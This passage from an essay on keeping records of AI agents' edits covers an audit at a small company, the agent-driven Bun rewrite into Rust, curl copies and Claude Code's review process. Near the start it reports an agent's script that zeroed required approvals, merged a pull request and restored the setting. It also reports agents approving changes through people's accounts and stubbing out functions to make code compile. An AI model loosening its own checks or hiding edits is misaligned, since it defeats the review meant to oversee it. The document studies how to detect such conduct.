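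The shared account also let agents change the rules they worked under. On September 29, before the stricter period began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. The settings looked normal afterward. Manji found the change in the session logs, since the company's GitHub plan didn't give access to the full audit log.

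A record that only compares finished versions of a file can't show an edit that an agent made and then undid. For example, if an agent disables a check to get a test running and restores the line before it commits, the diff is empty, even though the test result came from a different version of the program. The session log can show the edit if it includes every command and someone has kept it.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from people on a list of code owners, and letting only people change the protection settings. Separate accounts alone aren't enough, because on GitHub an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. A note of who decided isn't independent evidence if the agent can write it, so Manji says the approval should come from an account that no agent can use. Most of these measures were still plans when Manji wrote the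 paper.

The audit covers one small company, and Manji used Claude to help examine decisions that were partly Manji's own. The session logs came from a single computer, so they couldn't show whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals. The count of 71 approvals submitted by an agent is still solid, and agents could do the same wherever they use people's accounts. This also weakens Ottenheimer's proposal, made after the Sketch outage, that a named person should vouch for each AI-generated change, because a person's name on an approval is weak evidence that they vouched for the change if an agent could have put it there.

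### What it costs to keep the record

Storage is the easiest drawback to measure, and it is usually minor. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves a history for every piece of code it writes, including the test failures that led to each change. The history took up 5.57 times as much space as the code, mostly because one model's failure messages were so long. At that ratio, a one-megabyte program would have less than six megabytes of history. A log of every conversation would take more space, but for most companies the bigger problem would be finding anything in it. *TraceCoder* also notes that a line's tag can be uninformative, for instance when only the line's formatting changed.

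Privacy is a more serious problem. Someone updating a security policy might paste in the insurer's terms, an incident report with employees' names, or a password the agent needs to open a file. A log of the full conversation would include all of this, and a link from the published policy could lead readers to it. Manji could not release the logs from Bashi AI, partly because of client confidentiality. A team can reduce the risk by putting only a session number in the commit and restricting access to the log. It should also remove passwords before saving the log and decide how long to keep it. Claude Code deletes its session logs after about 30 days, so by March the compliance officer could no longer find out what someone had told the agent in the fall.

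Labels can also count against the people who use them honestly. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers reject tool-generated work outright or review it after human work. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, far fewer reviewers would accept a refactoring without further explanation if AI had written it. Some of this caution is justified, but it gives contributors a reason to leave the label off. Those who follow the rules and label their AI work then get more scrutiny than those who don't.

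Automatic recording removes part of that incentive because nobody has to volunteer the label. A team can also run the same comparison on every moved block or copied clause, whoever submitted it. People can get a word wrong too when they retype a paragraph, and checking their work takes no more effort than checking an agent's.

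## Complete rewrites, and code that nobody reads

Comparing an edit with the original works as long as the two versions share most of their text. When an agent translates a whole program into another programming language, almost no text is shared, so a diff marks nearly every line as new, and a record of who wrote each line can list the same agent for hundreds of thousands of lines. Some teams have also stopped reading most of their code and might never open a line-by-line history. In both situations, people can reasonably argue that good tests are a better way to check the agent's work than a record of its edits.

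The argument is stronger when code is quick to rewrite. In May 2026, agents translated a program called Bun into another programming language. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto said afterward that its team could probably switch to any language "in roughly a week or two" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a team can replace all of its code that quickly, the history of a single line may not matter for long.

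### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated it from Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes and leaks. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of model use at Anthropic's usual prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5, so the post is partly an advertisement, though Sumner is frank about what went wrong.

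Sumner wanted as few changes in behavior as possible, so the agents translated file by file instead of designing a new program. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Other agents determined how long the memory for every data field had to last and saved the results in a table. After a trial on three files, agents translated each of the 1,448 Zig files into a Rust file. One agent wrote the translation, two others checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them.

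The final diff added 1,009,272 lines. At the 400 lines an hour from the billing example, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read it, more than a year of full-time work. The 6,502 commits behind it were no easier to follow, since the agents made as many as 695 in an hour. Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig original, but also relied on checking that the reviewing agents caught discrepancies. When agents kept making the same mistake, such as replacing functions with empty ones to make the code compile, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

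The tests made this approach reasonable. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were actually running. The agents had not skipped or deleted any.

### What broke after the tests passed

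By July 8, about eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 things that the rewrite had broken, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified version of one:

```
Zig:   assert(add_file(path) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(path) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, every build of the program adds the file. In Rust, the compiler removes the entire `debug_assert!` line from release builds, which are the ones users normally run. Release builds therefore never added the file, and a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it stopped working in some projects.

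At Sketch, changing one word changed the meaning, but here the meaning changed even though the wording stayed nearly identical. Recording this line as a faithful translation would have been accurate about the text but misleading about the behavior. This case therefore supports the argument for tests, as long as they run on the release build.

Another fault supports keeping some kind of record. The Zig code had set aside memory for long filenames in blocks of 2,048. An agent used 64 as a temporary value and left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one. Nobody replaced it in time, so the number of filenames Bun could hold fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. The agent had documented the difference, but only in one comment among a million lines. A list of every temporary value that someone had to clear before release would probably have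 prevented this.

The rewrite was still a success by most standards, and a history of individual lines would have added little. Bun's next version fixed 128 bugs that people could reproduce in the last Zig release. There may have been more faults than the nineteen people had found, but many people had been running the new code. Anthropic had put it in Claude Code in June, which Willison later confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy.

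### Rewriting someone else's program

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In the fall of 2026, other people published at least two Rust versions of it. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. During those weeks, curl's own developers merged more than 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes that neither Rust version has.

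Stenberg doesn't dispute that agents can reproduce curl as it stood on a given day, because its documentation and thousands of tests amount to "a perfect specification". But curl keeps changing, so a copy can pass every test that existed when the work began and still be 200 fixes behind when it ends. Switching to a language like Rust doesn't make up for this. Stenberg estimates that it would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November.

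Stenberg has a stake in the original and had not spoken to the people behind the copies, who may only have wanted to show that it could be done. The copies could also catch up with the original. As Stenberg points out, curl averages about 11 commits a day, and agents could translate each one. But the agents would have to know which version of curl the copy started from and where each piece of C code ended up. The starting version serves the same purpose as the base in a three-way merge. Without it, nobody can tell whether a difference is a missing fix or a deliberate change.

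Bun's team had a much easier job because it owned both versions. It made its last Zig release in May, so later fixes only had to go into the Rust code. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and could often tell whether odd behavior was deliberate. The team could also accept some breakage, fix it and apologize to its own users.

Someone rewriting another person's program has none of these advantages, and neither does an operations team rewriting a policy that the compliance officer answers for. Osmani (2026) draws a similar line in *Agentic Code Review* between a solo developer with no users and a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The solo developer loses very little by throwing away the history.

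### Teams that read less of their code

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to company systems, went further than Bun. In February 2026 it described a team that forbids people to write or review code. They write specifications instead, along with scenarios that describe what a user should be able to accomplish. The team often keeps the scenarios away from the code so that agents can't write a program merely to pass them. The programs run against imitations of services such as Okta and Slack, so the team can simulate failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the real ones.

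Simulating failures is useful because the error at Sketch was in code that runs only when a request fails. But a language model judges whether the results would satisfy a user, and in DELEGATE-52 model judges rated damaged documents too highly. A scenario also covers only what somebody thought to describe. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that agents' work must be specified well enough for someone to check that it is correct, and much existing software has never been specified that well.

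The team that makes Claude Code takes a more moderate approach. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026), writing with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. They argue that whether a person read a change is a poor measure of its safety, and that a team should ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

A change to Claude Code goes through several checks:

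1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the diff without seeing the first one's reasoning.
2. After the pull request opens, agents search it for bugs and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the merge.
3. A program estimates the risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people.
4. Anthropic's employees use the change before customers do, and the team can turn off a feature or reverse a faulty change quickly.

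Some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automated checks.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before:

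2 × 0.6 = 1.2

Better models may also explain some of the improvement. A team reverses only the faults it notices, so a silent change that causes no complaint counts as a success. Faults can take a while to trace even when users do complain. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says it spent a month investigating reports that Claude's responses had worsened. It traced them to three separate changes and had resolved all three by April 20.

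paddo, a developer who also uses agents to review code, objects that every automated reviewer in this process is Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, several copies of it voting on a finding will share it. paddo's own logs contained 51 reviews in which a different company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One was a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out, which is again an error in handling failure.

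The evidence is rough, as paddo admits. Twelve of the 29 reviews concerned a single large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. Still, adding a second model takes little effort, and it responds to the worry about agents reviewing their own work.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Such a team can still get some use out of a history that nobody browses, because when something breaks, people who don't remember why a line exists have only the history to consult. They can also have an agent read it for them. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a clean history made most models better at repairing faulty patches.

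### When tests are enough

Tests can mostly replace a detailed record if the old program still runs, the tests cover nearly everything that matters, and the team can easily undo the change. Bun nearly met all three conditions. Anyone who suspected a fault could run the last Zig release on the same input. The test suite was huge, and Sumner merged the Rust code weeks before declaring it ready for release.

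Few programs have tests that good, and the existing tests in Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing experiment missed more than a fifth of the faulty refactorings. A team can make up for weak tests by running the old and new versions side by side, but only if it keeps the old one working. It also has to consider which effects it can't undo. For example, it can restore last week's billing program in minutes, but it can't recall 3,000 incorrect invoices that the new program has already sent.

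Undocumented behavior is a harder case. When decoding certain text files with an odd number of bytes, Bun's Zig code ignored the leftover byte, but the Rust version crashed. Few specifications would mention such a detail, and a test for it exists only if someone has already run into it. An owner who is also the program's main user can simply fix the problem, but when a dozen other teams depend on the program, each may rely on a different detail, and the team doing the rewrite can't decide for all of them which details matter.

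Policies and contracts fail the first condition because nobody can run them. A company could write something like a test suite for its security policy, with 50 questions and agreed answers, and have a model answer them from the new version. A question such as "Does an employee have to report a lost laptop within 24 hours?" would catch a change from "must" to "should", provided that someone had thought to ask it and the model noticed the difference. But in a dispute, the insurer's lawyers will go by the wording, even if the model answered every question correctly.

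Anthropic doesn't seem to think that tests can settle such matters either. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the Claude Code team leaves style, routine bugs and tests to Claude but wants a lawyer involved in decisions about legal risk and experts reviewing security-sensitive code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of a project, and where Claude may approve them instead. The tool reads these rules from the project's main version, so a pull request can't loosen the rule that applies to it. A company that kept its policies in the same system could let Claude approve changes to the introductions but require the compliance officer's approval for changes to the binding clauses.

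### Records that survive a rewrite

A team that gives up on a line-by-line history can still keep a much shorter record. It needs the exact version the rewrite started from, a map from the old files to the new ones, and a list of the differences that somebody intended. Suppose an agent translates the billing program into Rust:

| Old file | New file | Intended difference |
|---|---|---|
| fees.py | fees.rs | None |
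| invoices.py | invoices.rs, tax.rs | Rounds once per invoice, not once per line |
| fax.py | None | Customers can no longer get invoices by fax |
| None | retry.rs | Tries a failed payment three times |

The finance team can read this table without knowing either language. A program can confirm that nothing is missing from it, as with the merge plan. For a rewrite the size of Bun's, the map would have about 1,450 rows, most with "None" in the last column, and a reader could skip to the others. Bun's agents used matching file names, which already provide most of the map.

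The list of intended differences is much more useful if the team also runs both versions on the same inputs. Suppose it runs them on 10,000 old invoices and 312 totals differ. If the new rounding rule accounts for 300 of these, a person has to investigate only the other 12, instead of all 312. Those 12 are either mistakes or changes that somebody forgot to list. Without the comparison, the team would know only about the differences that the agent or its owner was already aware of.

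The same three items help keep a copy of someone else's program up to date with the original. If curl's developers fix a bug in one C file, the map shows which Rust files probably need the same fix, and the starting version shows whether the copy already includes it. The list of differences shows where the copy departs from the original on purpose, so that the agent doesn't mistake those changes for errors and undo them.

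For a rewritten policy, the equivalent of the file map is a clause table like the one for the equipment rules. The table's extra detail helps make up for the lack of tests. A million-line program needs less detail. Neither a file map nor a list alone would have revealed that Rust was dropping the `debug_assert!` line from release builds. But once a user reported that pages had stopped updating, a developer could have used the map to open the Zig and Rust files side by side and search a few hundred lines instead of a million.
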